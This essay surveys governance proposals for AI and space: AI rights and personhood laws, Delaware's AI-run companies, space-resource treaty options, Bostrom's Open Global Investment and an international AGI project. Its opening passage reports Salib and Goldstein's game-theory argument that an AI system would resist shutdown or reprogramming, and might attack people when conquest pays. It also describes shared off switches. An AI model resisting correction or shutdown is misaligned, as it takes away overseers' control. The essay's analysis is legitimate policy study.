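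Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80 per cent, the owner has a strong reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has an equally strong reason to resist, because either would stop it from pursuing its goals. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

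As a made-up example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual conflict is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and leaves the victim with 0. Attacking is better against a peaceful opponent (4 rather than 3) and against a hostile one (1 rather than 0), so both attack. Now suppose the two sides can trade, with people supplying computing power, for example, and receiving a cure for a disease. If trade adds 5 to the value of peace for each side, staying peaceful is worth 8 against a peaceful opponent, while attacking is still worth only 4.

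Salib and Goldstein think other measures do less. Threatening a system with punishment has little effect if it already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily benefits one side at the other's expense, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. This criticism also applies to Bostrom and Shulman's plan to compensate stored systems later, since a stored system cannot sue if nobody revives it. A contract for a small exchange is easier to enforce, and each side has a reason to keep its word if it wants to trade again. Salib and Goldstein consider political rights "probably superfluous", so their proposal would not give votes to copies.

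Even with trade, attacking remains the best response to an attack (1 rather than 0), so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. And if conquest were worth 9 to the winner, an AI system that was sure of winning would attack despite the trade. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from long-run trade to be enormous, and argue that people could still offer something even if AI systems were better at everything. For example, a system that earns $10,000 an hour designing drugs loses money by doing a job that a person would do for $50. This argument is weaker if the system can be copied cheaply, because it could assign the job to a copy. People would then keep the work only where they cost less than the computing power needed to replace them.

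Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reach the opposite conclusion about much the same set of rights. They think that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even conscious ones would be poor candidates for personhood because they are swarm-like, whereas personhood belongs to an individual who endures over time. They argue that almost any right granted to AI, including the right to run a company without people, would start a slide towards human disempowerment. They recommend that every AI system be under a human's control, that AI systems be registered, and that developers prefer designs with the least capacity for consciousness.

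Both papers are blueprints in the sense used here, and they are specific enough that it is easy to see where they disagree. Salib and Goldstein think that an AI system with property has something to lose and will behave accordingly, while Hoel and Aguirre think it will use the property to gain more power. A list of questions about AI rights might never have revealed this disagreement.

### Legislatures that did not wait

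In 2023, Bostrom and Shulman thought it premature to call for government regulation, presumably meaning protections for digital minds, and expected none of note until AI had advanced dramatically. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine US states have moved in the other direction, introducing or enacting laws that declare AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho had already enacted its law in 2022, and North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged the Utah law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

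Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. The House vote was 93 to 2. In Oklahoma, a bill passed the House 94 to 2 but stalled in the Senate, and its sponsor hopes to bring back some of the ideas (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio's bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly. The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington as pending in June. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky was planning another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

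Some of these texts go well beyond a definition. The Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), an official summary for legislators, explains that the bill would also bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability. The bill would therefore rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal. But the bar on property does not follow from the declaration about sentience, because companies own property and nobody considers them sentient.

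Parts of the legislation have become fixed in the way people fear academic proposals will. The bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of eleven kinds of thing that cannot be persons, with definitions copied from Utah's law. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, and its list puts AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. None of the nine measures expires after a set time or requires anyone to review the science. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary law, so the Regulatory Review's essay goes too far in describing the measures as closing the question permanently, though anyone who wants a repeal will have to make the case and find the votes.

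Other governments are moving the opposite way. Delaware has a draft law that would let an AI agent manage a new kind of company in a supervised trial. The company could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). Delaware's decision could matter far beyond the state, because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed "non-human corporations" (Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*).

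The best argument against only listing questions is that three states had answered a question missing from Mogensen and colleagues' list before they published it in July 2024.

### What an option map could have added

"Personhood" combines several decisions that a legislature could make separately. It could decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, whether a system may hold property, and what should happen if later evidence suggested that some systems can suffer. A short comparison of arrangements might have looked like this:

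| Arrangement | Main assumption | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI from "person" with no end date, as in Tennessee | No future system will need legal standing | Simple, and clear to courts | New evidence prompts no review |
| Exclude AI for ten years, then vote again, as The Regulatory Review suggests | The science may change | The same rule today, with a fixed date for a second look | Less certainty for firms after the tenth year |
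| Let AI run companies in a supervised trial, as in the Delaware draft | Supervision will reveal problems early | Evidence from real businesses | Firms may come to depend on the trial |
| Grant rights to contract, own and sue, as Salib and Goldstein propose | Trade will be worth more to AI than conflict | A reason for AI systems to keep the peace | AI systems could accumulate wealth and power |
| Require human control of every system, as Hoel and Aguirre propose | People can keep control in practice | A person answers for each system | No standing for a system that can suffer |

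Whether legislators would have used such a map depends on why they acted. Some sponsors were worried about liability. Oklahoma's sponsor, Cody Maynard, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", and Kentucky's wants to prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal charges. The option in the second row gives them everything they need, though it requires one more clause. Maynard also told reporters that he "had to do a lot of education with people" about his AI bills. Legislators in that position might well read two pages that set out the choices.

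Other sponsors had reasons that no comparison of options would have addressed. When asked how he could be confident that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", the belief that humans are made in God's image. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article on AI and embryos, legislators in Idaho and Utah seem to have believed that extending personhood beyond *Homo sapiens* dilutes human rights. In Washington, AI was one item in a dispute about rivers. A map of the options might have persuaded such sponsors to accept a review date, but probably not to change the rule.

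Publishing a map could also have led to earlier bans. Utah's sponsor reportedly wanted to stop anyone from "weaponizing" personhood, and a map that listed AI property rights in its fourth row would have given him an example. Bostrom and Shulman had a similar concern when they advised people in the field not to stir up public controversy. But that advice matters less once the bills exist, and by 2024 a legislator could copy Utah's wording without knowing the philosophical literature.

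*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the draft bill in the state's General Assembly. The bill would exempt many of the records that AI-run companies submit to regulators from the state's freedom of information law, making it harder for outsiders to judge the trial. The chairman of the US House Oversight Committee has already asked the governor for documents (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). A comparison of trial designs published now could reach legislators before they vote, and could include a version with public records and a closing date.

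## Options for space resources before a default is set

Delaware's legislators can still choose between designs for a trial, but diplomats negotiating over space resources start from a treaty that is nearly sixty years old. Several states have already passed laws that interpret it in favour of their own companies.

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill, who works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to AGI, gives two reasons why the rules for space could matter so much. The first is that a country or company could use the Sun's energy to outgrow every rival without fighting anyone, so a lead of a year or two in AI could become permanent. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so capturing a millionth of it would provide a thousand times all the sunlight that falls on the planet. The second reason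 is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, so whoever divides them may decide most of what happens afterwards.

Both reasons assume that machines will be able to build industry in space fairly soon. MacAskill thinks the people who could negotiate rules don't discuss them seriously because they consider very rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they are right, a rule written now about distant stars would have no effect for a long time.

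### Owning the ore but not the asteroid

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty leaves every state free to explore and use space. Its Article II bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". The Dominican Republic's delegate repeated this rule almost word for word in 2025, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. States must also authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so most space lawyers think a private firm cannot own an asteroid either.

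The treaty has no explicit rule about extracted material. One reading is based on fishing, where nobody owns the high seas but a crew owns the fish it lands. On the opposing reading, extracting ore appropriates a place by using it. The disagreement hardly matters for a few kilograms of Moon rock, but a firm that owns each tonne it digs out could end up owning the entire mass of an asteroid without ever claiming the asteroid.

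In 2015 the US Congress took the fishing view in the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act, which allows American citizens to "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" the space resources they recover, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. The act sets no limit on quantity. It defines a space resource as an "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", with water and minerals as examples. It is unclear whether this definition covers sunlight, the resource in MacAskill's first argument. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws, and Russia has criticised this approach.

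The Artemis Accords spread the American reading to other governments. They are non-binding principles for space exploration, which the United States and seven partners signed in 2020. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", and the word "inherently" leaves room for the view that some extraction does. The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around a site, where other operators should give notice and coordinate. The first operator to reach a small patch of lunar ice can draw a safety zone around it, although the zone is not a property claim. Morocco became the 64th signatory on 29 April 2026, according to Space in Africa's *African Nations Set Out Bold Space Agendas at COPUOS 69th Session* (2026). China and Russia have not signed.

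### Bans, approvals and triggers

MacAskill would like to delay large-scale extraction and settlement to keep options open. Governments could ban anyone from owning or using certain types or amounts of resource. They could also require multilateral approval before anyone claims or uses a resource, sign non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, or encourage a norm. A restriction could be permanent or temporary, or it could start only when some condition holds. It could apply to the number of objects sent into orbit, to resources elsewhere in the Solar System, or to resources beyond it.

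Four forms, three kinds of timing and three subjects give 36 combinations. MacAskill doesn't compare their advantages and disadvantages, so he has supplied the parts of an option map but hasn't completed it. He warns that he has not vetted his ideas deeply and expects many to turn out "misguided or even net-negative".

He gives two examples of an "if-then" rule. One would take effect once an intelligence explosion had begun, and the other once the space economy had grown to 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such rules more easily because they give up nothing today, but the rules depend on reliable triggers. The country leading an intelligence explosion would have an obvious reason to deny that one had started. People can check the 1 per cent threshold, although statisticians would first have to agree on what the space economy includes, such as whether satellite television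 counts.

A rule with a good trigger could still come too late. If the space economy doubled every six months relative to Earth's, it would grow from 1 per cent of the size of Earth's to the same size in about three years and four months. The UN group now drafting principles on space resources started work in 2022 and hopes to finish in 2027. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on the whole rule before the trigger is reached, because a promise to start talks once it is reached would be nearly worthless.

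The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement promised to set up an international regime for the Moon's resources when exploitation was "about to become feasible". Most of the agreement also covers the rest of the Solar System. Fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. American opponents argued at the time that the agreement would work as a moratorium on exploitation until states agreed on the regime.

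MacAskill's most specific proposal is a clause that negotiators could add to any new space law or treaty. It would require international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System or ownership of anything there. In another version, a mission could leave only if others had verified that its purpose was scientific and not to acquire resources. That exception would be hard to police, since a probe that can build copies of itself for research can also mine.

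MacAskill thinks small changes in wording could matter a great deal later. He points out that the Outer Space Treaty keeps referring to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the others were an afterthought, even though those in the Solar System alone hold vastly more resources than the Moon.

He also wants every major new law or institution to lapse unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years. The satellite organisation Intelsat began under interim agreements. The term could be 20 calendar years, or it could depend on how much computation had taken place, so that laws would expire sooner when events sped up. For example, if a law lapsed after 20 times the computation done in its first year, and computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the law would lapse during its fourth year rather than after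 20 years.

### Setting a default on purpose

MacAskill expects that the world probably won't choose to delay, so he also asks how to divide space resources. Should everyone get an equal share, and if so, does "everyone" include past and future generations and digital people? What should happen to the shares of people who don't value owning a distant star system? Should owners be allowed to create beings that suffer terribly? How many star systems should people leave as nature reserves, and what rules should there be for meeting an alien civilisation? How much should individuals own, how much should people govern collectively, and who should make decisions about the collective part?

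MacAskill writes that he has no good answers to these questions. Yet earlier in the essay, he hopes that public discussion of the right policies "could set defaults" for the countries and companies that eventually negotiate. Writers in this field usually use "default" as a warning, but he treats setting one as a benefit. A few months earlier, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse had also recommended starting early on designing institutions for new areas, including a legal framework for property claims in space.

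These positions are compatible if people can recognise a bad rule without knowing the best one. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that the rule in practice will be "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab a resource holds it indefinitely. This rule rewards haste, gives most people nothing, and could end in lock-in. It clearly fails the "vector field" paper's criterion of universal benefit, and declining to propose an alternative would leave it in place.

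Besides rejecting some options, public discussion tends to produce a favourite, which may be whichever option is easiest to state. Suppose the first widely read article proposes, perhaps only as an illustration, an equal share for every living person. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars and Earth has about eight billion people, so each person would get around a dozen stars. Negotiators could start from that figure, and anyone speaking for future generations or digital minds would then have to justify taking any stars from those shares.

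A deliberate default is much easier to defend if it settles who must agree before anyone acts but not how space resources are divided. A later generation could lift a ban on sending probes to other stars, but it probably could not recall probes already sent. If everyone were promised an equal share of the stars, people would start selling and borrowing against their shares as soon as they believed the promise, and cancelling the scheme would mean taking their property. MacAskill's extrasolar clause is therefore a better candidate for an early default than any answer to his questions about allocation.

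MacAskill notes that few experts work on space governance, so convincing them is feasible, and that decision-makers may have only a few years between realising that settlement is coming and seeing it happen. The same conditions would help a worse proposal just as much. If the clause meets little pushback because hardly anyone is paying attention, that is not evidence that people agree with it. Its proposers should publish their reasons alongside it and say who stands to lose.

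### Who gains from a delay

A delay clause affects who has power before resources are divided, and often who has it afterwards, even though postponing the division can look neutral.

A ban on large-scale extraction in the Solar System would take an advantage away from the country with the best rockets and give countries behind it time to catch up. A company that had invested in asteroid mining might go bankrupt. However, a ban would not always help weaker countries. It would keep economic competition on Earth, where the leader in AI might already own most of the chips and power stations, and deny a country with few minerals a possible new supply.

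MacAskill also lists agreements not to seize space resources in the near term among the ways to slow an intelligence explosion, because they could lower the eventual ceiling on industrial growth by about nine orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks faster growth would save lives could reasonably say that such a ban closes an option.

What happens when a delay ends matters as much as how long it lasts. If a 20-year ban lapses with no agreement, seizers keepers returns, and whichever country is strongest by then can win the race for resources. That country would have good reason to stall the talks in the nineteenth year. By contrast, when a law granting ownership expires, companies have to ask for permission again.

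A ban with no end date has the opposite problem, because it favours anyone who wants to keep the ban. The effect of the extrasolar clause depends on what counts as "international agreement". The UN space committee has 110 member states and decides by consensus. If the clause required its approval, a single government could block extrasolar missions forever. With a two-thirds vote, 74 members could authorise a mission, even if none of them could launch one. If only states with interstellar technology had a vote, the decision would return to the countries that would have won the race anyway.

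Waiting is also worthwhile only if later decision-makers are at least as wise and accountable as those who could decide now. MacAskill pairs delay with efforts to prevent AI-enabled autocracy, and the two depend on each other. If a small group takes power during the wait, the clause will have preserved space resources for that group.

Neither kind of delay is neutral, but one could do much more harm than the other. Many stars will shine for billions of years, so waiting 50 years to settle them would waste almost nothing, though it would disappoint people who wanted to go. Keeping industry out of the Solar System for 50 years could deprive living people of large benefits. The extrasolar clause seems defensible as a precaution that sacrifices little, provided that it defines "agreement". A ban within the Solar System needs a separate justification, and the argument about keeping options open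 provides only part of it.

### One text by consensus

Governments are already negotiating over resources in the Solar System, through a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The group has to develop "a set of initial recommended principles", according to *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from UNOOSA, the UN office that supports the committee. The committee would need to agree on the principles by consensus, and the UN General Assembly could then adopt them.

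The group began in 2022 with something like a list of open problems. It asked states which resources and activities it should cover and what a new framework might achieve, then collected and summarised their views. Its workplan scheduled a draft for 2026, but the vice-chair issued one on 27 March 2025, and revised versions followed in July, October and December. The UNOOSA page lists written contributions to the draft from 18 states, including China and Russia but not the United States.

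The negotiators are working towards a single text, and the alternatives remain mostly as rival wordings in square brackets. The first part of the mid-2025 version, COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, sets out principles whose headings seem to reflect a general common understanding, and ends with extra wording that individual members had proposed. The draft shows where governments disagree, but it doesn't work as an option map because it doesn't explain what would follow from each choice. The brackets must also be removed before the committee can adopt the text.

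One bracketed sentence concerns the gap in the 1967 treaty. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), by the observer organisation Space Renaissance International, discusses a possible Principle 2(E), under which extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation. The phrase comes from the Artemis Accords, a non-binding document that eight governments signed, and within five years it had become candidate wording for the whole UN. It has not hardened in the sense used here, since states are openly arguing about it and had not reached a common understanding. But it is now the text that critics have to amend, and one of the bracketed additions would make it subject to other principles.

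Another bracketed passage, in a May 2025 preamble from COPUOS, states that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. Even if COPUOS keeps this passage, a government could copy a principle into national law without the preamble.

The group's chair, Steven Freeland, gave the latest timetable in April 2026, in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. A consolidated draft was due to reach member states in all the UN's official languages by early September. The group could then hold up to six meetings, starting on 24 September, before the next legal session, and would aim for consensus by 2027.

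The parent committee has since ended its June session without a report, and so without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027, according to Martinez (2026) in *COPUOS at a turning point*. Italy, which holds the chair, was to seek agreement on both by October. Martinez blamed geopolitical tension, the committee's growing membership and the UN's shortage of cash. In February the United States had rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and in June China and others insisted on keeping the old term.

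On the final day, delegates discussed how the draft report classified its paragraphs, a question related to hedging. The secretariat had added headings to show delegates which paragraphs recorded procedure, views or decisions. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair planned to remove these headings from the final version. China and the United States discussed whether two widely shared statements were views or decisions, and the committee moved both to the decisions. Later in the meeting, the American delegate objected that removing some of the headings would cause more confusion. Without them, readers would have had to tell views from decisions by verbs such as "noted" and "reaffirmed".

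Plans for a fourth UN space conference, UNISPACE IV, in 2027 are also unsettled. The first three were held in 1968, 1982 and 1999, and the fourth would mark the Outer Space Treaty's sixtieth anniversary. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* called 2027 a pivotal year because work on space resources, lunar activities and the long-term sustainability of space would converge then. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, from May 2025, listed space resources among the topics and suggested 12 to 23 July 2027, but left the dates in brackets.

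By June 2026 Italy's proposal for the conference had 30 co-sponsors, according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). China also spoke in favour, but the committee could not reach consensus. The chair proposed settling the matter between sessions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a state objects before a deadline. The outcome would then go to the General Assembly. Austria had offered a significant sum to host the conference, but Martinez noted that other states would have to cover a shortfall.

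MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation of major new agreements by around 2027 therefore needs correcting. The working group's timetable provides for at most a set of recommended principles that year, and its mandate leaves any further rules, along with benefit sharing, to later work. A weak text in 2027 would be less likely to lock in a bad design for another sixty years. But it would also leave American, Luxembourgish, Emirati and Japanese companies relying for longer on national laws that set no limit on how much they may take.

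## A model offered for comparison: Open Global Investment

In AI, as in space, private companies are moving ahead under national law while governments discuss alternatives. Many proposals for AGI would replace those companies with a new institution, such as a national project or an international laboratory. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model, open global investment (OGI), that keeps the companies and opens their ownership to investors worldwide. Bostrom thinks the present situation already roughly approximates OGI.

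### How the model works

One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments anywhere, including governments that are rivals of the host country, could buy their shares. The host government, which Bostrom mostly takes to be the United States, would set safety rules and could block a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise a company, impose confiscatory taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell. The companies would strengthen their governance, for example by having the board meet more often and giving it its own resources for internal oversight.

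The OGI-1 variant has a single leading company, and OGI-N has several. Bostrom does not favor either. OGI-N is closer to the present situation and would bring the usual benefits of competition. Under OGI-1, the leader could stop for a few months to test safeguards without being overtaken by a less careful rival. But governments would have to hold competitors back, perhaps by restricting their access to chips, or let the leader buy them.

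Bostrom describes only one variant in detail, US-OGI-1, which involves an American company called AGI Corp. The company would have three classes of share, carrying one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders. Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrative, but under such a scheme ownership and control could diverge widely. If AGI Corp issued a million one-vote shares and a thousand 1,000-vote shares, holders of the 1,000-vote shares would receive about 0.1 per cent of the profits and cast half the votes.

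AGI Corp could make expropriation harder by putting some of its data centres abroad. It could also give several foreign governments a shared off switch for its American data centres. Each government would hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals, and the data centres would run only while enough signals arrived. If nine governments took part and at least four signals were required, any six could stop the machines by staying silent, but no single government could.

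Bostrom relies on property law because courts have tested it for a long time, whereas a new institution might face its first serious test during an intelligence explosion. He also expects wide ownership to protect the company, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if a government seized it and rival states would gain from its success. He thinks the model has a realistic chance of adoption because it requires relatively little change.

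Bostrom also argues that OGI would be fairer than nationalisation. About 4.2 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. If they owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is small, and it assumes that ownership of AGI Corp would follow the same pattern as share ownership in general. If founders and early investors kept large stakes, ownership would be more unequal, and three classes of share could make voting even more so. His geographical argument is stronger. Nationalisation would exclude 95.8 per cent of humanity from ownership, while under OGI a foreigner with savings could buy shares, and a government or charity could buy them for people without savings.

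### Against a Manhattan Project, a CERN and an Intelsat

Bostrom compares OGI with three models named after older projects. In a Manhattan Project for AGI, one government would build it, as the United States built the atomic bomb. A CERN for AGI would be a joint international laboratory, like the physics centre that runs the Large Hadron Collider. In an Intelsat for AGI, states would own the project together and vote roughly in proportion to what they invested. His main criteria are inclusiveness, practicality and incentive compatibility, meaning whether a model gives the people who would have to accept it a reason to do so.

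| Question | OGI | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Investors anywhere, including states | One country | Member states | Member states, roughly by investment |
| Would AI companies accept it? | Probably, since they keep their firms | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely, though some might win contracts |
| Who pays? | Mostly private investors | One government | Governments | Governments |
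| How soon could it start? | At once, from existing firms | Perhaps slowly | Slowly | Slowly, because it needs a treaty |
| What might it do better than OGI? | | Bostrom lists nothing | States might close their own projects for it more readily | More legitimacy, and better tax terms for countries other than the host |

None of the four would stop rival projects by itself. The Soviet Union answered the original Intelsat with a network of its own, Intersputnik.

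In August 2025 Bostrom added an appendix that compares property rights with international agreements. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that British and American cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Under American law, a new statute can override an earlier treaty. But the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation. Bostrom acknowledges that the government has sometimes frozen or seized foreign assets in national security crises. This exception weakens the case for OGI where it matters most, because the investors most at risk of seizure would be rival states such as China, which OGI is supposed to dissuade from racing.

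### A stopgap made of property

Bostrom means OGI mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He finds it very hard to picture good government for a world people share with many kinds of digital minds, and hopes later decision-makers will see more clearly and have superintelligent advisers. He also expects OGI to shape the initial conditions for whatever comes next.

A commenter on LessWrong, where the paper was reposted in August, thought the stopgap would become permanent because the company would be powerful enough to protect its owners. The model's central promise of secure ownership makes this more likely. Investors will trust AGI Corp only if governments find it very hard to take their shares away, and the shares don't expire when superintelligence arrives. Bostrom told another critic that governments could still redistribute some of the gains, for instance through an extra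 10 per cent tax on incomes above a trillion dollars, but that rates approaching 100 per cent would be incompatible with the model. A later generation could therefore tax the owners but could not replace them without breaking the promise that persuaded them to invest. This is a serious weakness in a temporary arrangement, and the paper includes no closing date or review clause to reduce it.

### Where the hedge appears

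In the preamble to the LessWrong version, Bostrom says he wants the model "explicitly developed as an option" for people to weigh against the alternatives, which is almost exactly the definition of a developed option. He adds that he is not offering it out of "a very high level of conviction".

The original paper on Bostrom's website has no preamble. In the abstract, he calls the model "very imperfect" but argues that it has advantages over prominent alternatives, especially if AGI arrives soon. In the introduction, he tentatively concludes that the model appears relatively attractive. He does not explain until the fourth appendix that he presented it to help people discuss its merits against other approaches, and that a full comparison is outside the paper's scope.

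The paper presents its model as flawed and its conclusion as tentative, but it leaves out the most useful hedge, Bostrom's comment under the LessWrong version that he "could easily imagine coming to favor other approaches". Readers can't infer this from the flaws the paper lists, because an author can think a design very imperfect and still be convinced that governments should adopt it, as many supporters of parliamentary democracy are.

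He also writes that someone who favours OGI might want to resist proposals, such as nationalisation, that would lead further away from it. A legislator who read only the paper could reasonably take it as a cautious recommendation of OGI.

Not every copy includes the preamble. A podcast narration of Bostrom's post starts with it, but the Chinese translation, Bostrom's *开放式全球投资作为AGI的治理模式* (2025), goes straight from the title to the abstract. Adding the preamble to the abstract as one more sentence would have kept it in every later copy.

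### How readers took it

The LessWrong post included the preamble, but the curator who picked it for wider circulation still saw a "plausible candidate for a new worthwhile direction" for people's efforts, while doubting how it compared with working to stop AGI development altogether. The curator asked for amendments and for arguments against the model, so the invitation to compare had some effect. But the curator described the model as one company whose voting shares would roughly approximate a global democracy. Bostrom had left the number of companies open, and votes would be proportional to shares, so the rich could buy more votes.

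Another commenter objected most to the proposal restricting AGI to a single entity, and someone pointed out that the paper also covers OGI-N. Both commenters seem to have mistaken the worked example, AGI Corp, for the model itself. Bostrom says in the paper that he is agnostic between one entity and several, but he gives AGI Corp a name, a share structure and twelve numbered features, while covering OGI-N in only a few paragraphs.

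Wei Dai objected on moral grounds that OGI seemed to legitimise enormous rewards for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous, and he thought the paper should have discussed this. He had turned down an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the risk of human extinction. By August 2025 the company was planning a funding round at $170 billion. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money that people had made under the existing rules, and that moral praise or blame might be a better response.

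In the blog post *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Bostrom's hedge in full and judged the model to be a marginal improvement on the present. He thought its main weakness was that it assumes the rule of law. In his view, the US government's recent dealings with the chipmaker Intel had shown that it could take things even if it had promised not to. He also quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who joked that Bostrom had reinvented capitalism "with the rule of law and light regulation". Bostrom had already written in the preamble that OGI "is basically the status quo", so the joke doesn't work as a criticism of the full paper.

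By October, *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025) was introducing the model to newcomers. It keeps the hedges that OGI is a feasible compromise and a temporary system, and it covers the main criticisms with Bostrom's replies, but it omits his lack of strong conviction. It also adds precision that Bostrom's paper lacks, in a table that rates OGI and its rivals on about twenty features. A note explains that many of the ratings are Algon's own judgement. One of these gives a CERN for AGI a "high" concentration of power, a claim Bostrom does not make. Anyone who copies the rating without the note will probably attribute it to him.

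No government appears to have cited OGI as a basis for policy by late 2026, though some recent developments fit the model and others conflict with it. Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and other countries have begun to include AI-focused sovereign wealth funds in their long-term plans, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic, which was still private when Bostrom wrote, has filed to sell shares to the public. According to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026), trading was expected to start in the week of 18 November. Meanwhile, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that leading American AI firms hand over half their equity to a federal fund. The government would hold voting shares and seats on their boards, the Hoover Institution reports. This would share out the wealth, but OGI is designed to rule out transfers of this kind.

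None of these events shows that Bostrom's paper had any influence. Companies sold shares long before he wrote it, and most of his model is already the status quo, so the paper could hardly turn it into a default. It could instead have the effect Wei Dai feared and give an unplanned situation the legitimacy of a governance model. But people rarely examine an arrangement that nobody has written down, and Bostrom's paper got them to argue about who should own AGI companies, what those owners deserve and whether anyone can trust the US government's promises.

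### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

An international project might address four of these readers' objections, which concern American promises, Chinese rivals, rich founders and the speed of the race. MacAskill describes such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its title implies a recommendation. The text is essentially the same as that of *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, whose ranked criteria came up earlier, but the two titles give very different impressions of how sure MacAskill is.

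The text is closer to the modest title. MacAskill tentatively thinks that an international project is feasible and desirable. He is more confident that somebody should work out the best version in advance, in case a sudden shock makes political leaders want one quickly. He warns in the introduction that the specifics are "almost certainly off-base", and writes in a note at the top that he doesn't plan to continue this line of research. His support also depends on the alternatives, which he sees as a US-only government project, regulated private companies and a UN-led project. He worries that, compared with private companies, an international project could be bureaucratic and concentrate power, and that it would be an unusual way to govern anything.

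The design is much more specific than OGI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. China could join later. Members would agree not to train very large AI models (above 10²⁷ computing operations) outside the project without its approval. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Half of its computing power would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches. If technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it.

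The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent together, and countries that obey the rules 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be allocated by equity, so the United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. According to MacAskill's summary of the design, they would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

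The draft treaty in his appendix leaves out that second condition. Companies and individuals may buy shares but get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have at least 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. It could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. With the second condition, it would need five other founders to agree. MacAskill's main aim for the voting rules was to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence, and the omission could defeat that aim. The mistake can be found because the draft gives exact voting rules, which a proposal for "meaningful international oversight" would not.

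### Beginning with an interim agreement

The draft treaty is also explicitly an interim arrangement. Members must make definitive arrangements no more than five years after AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner.

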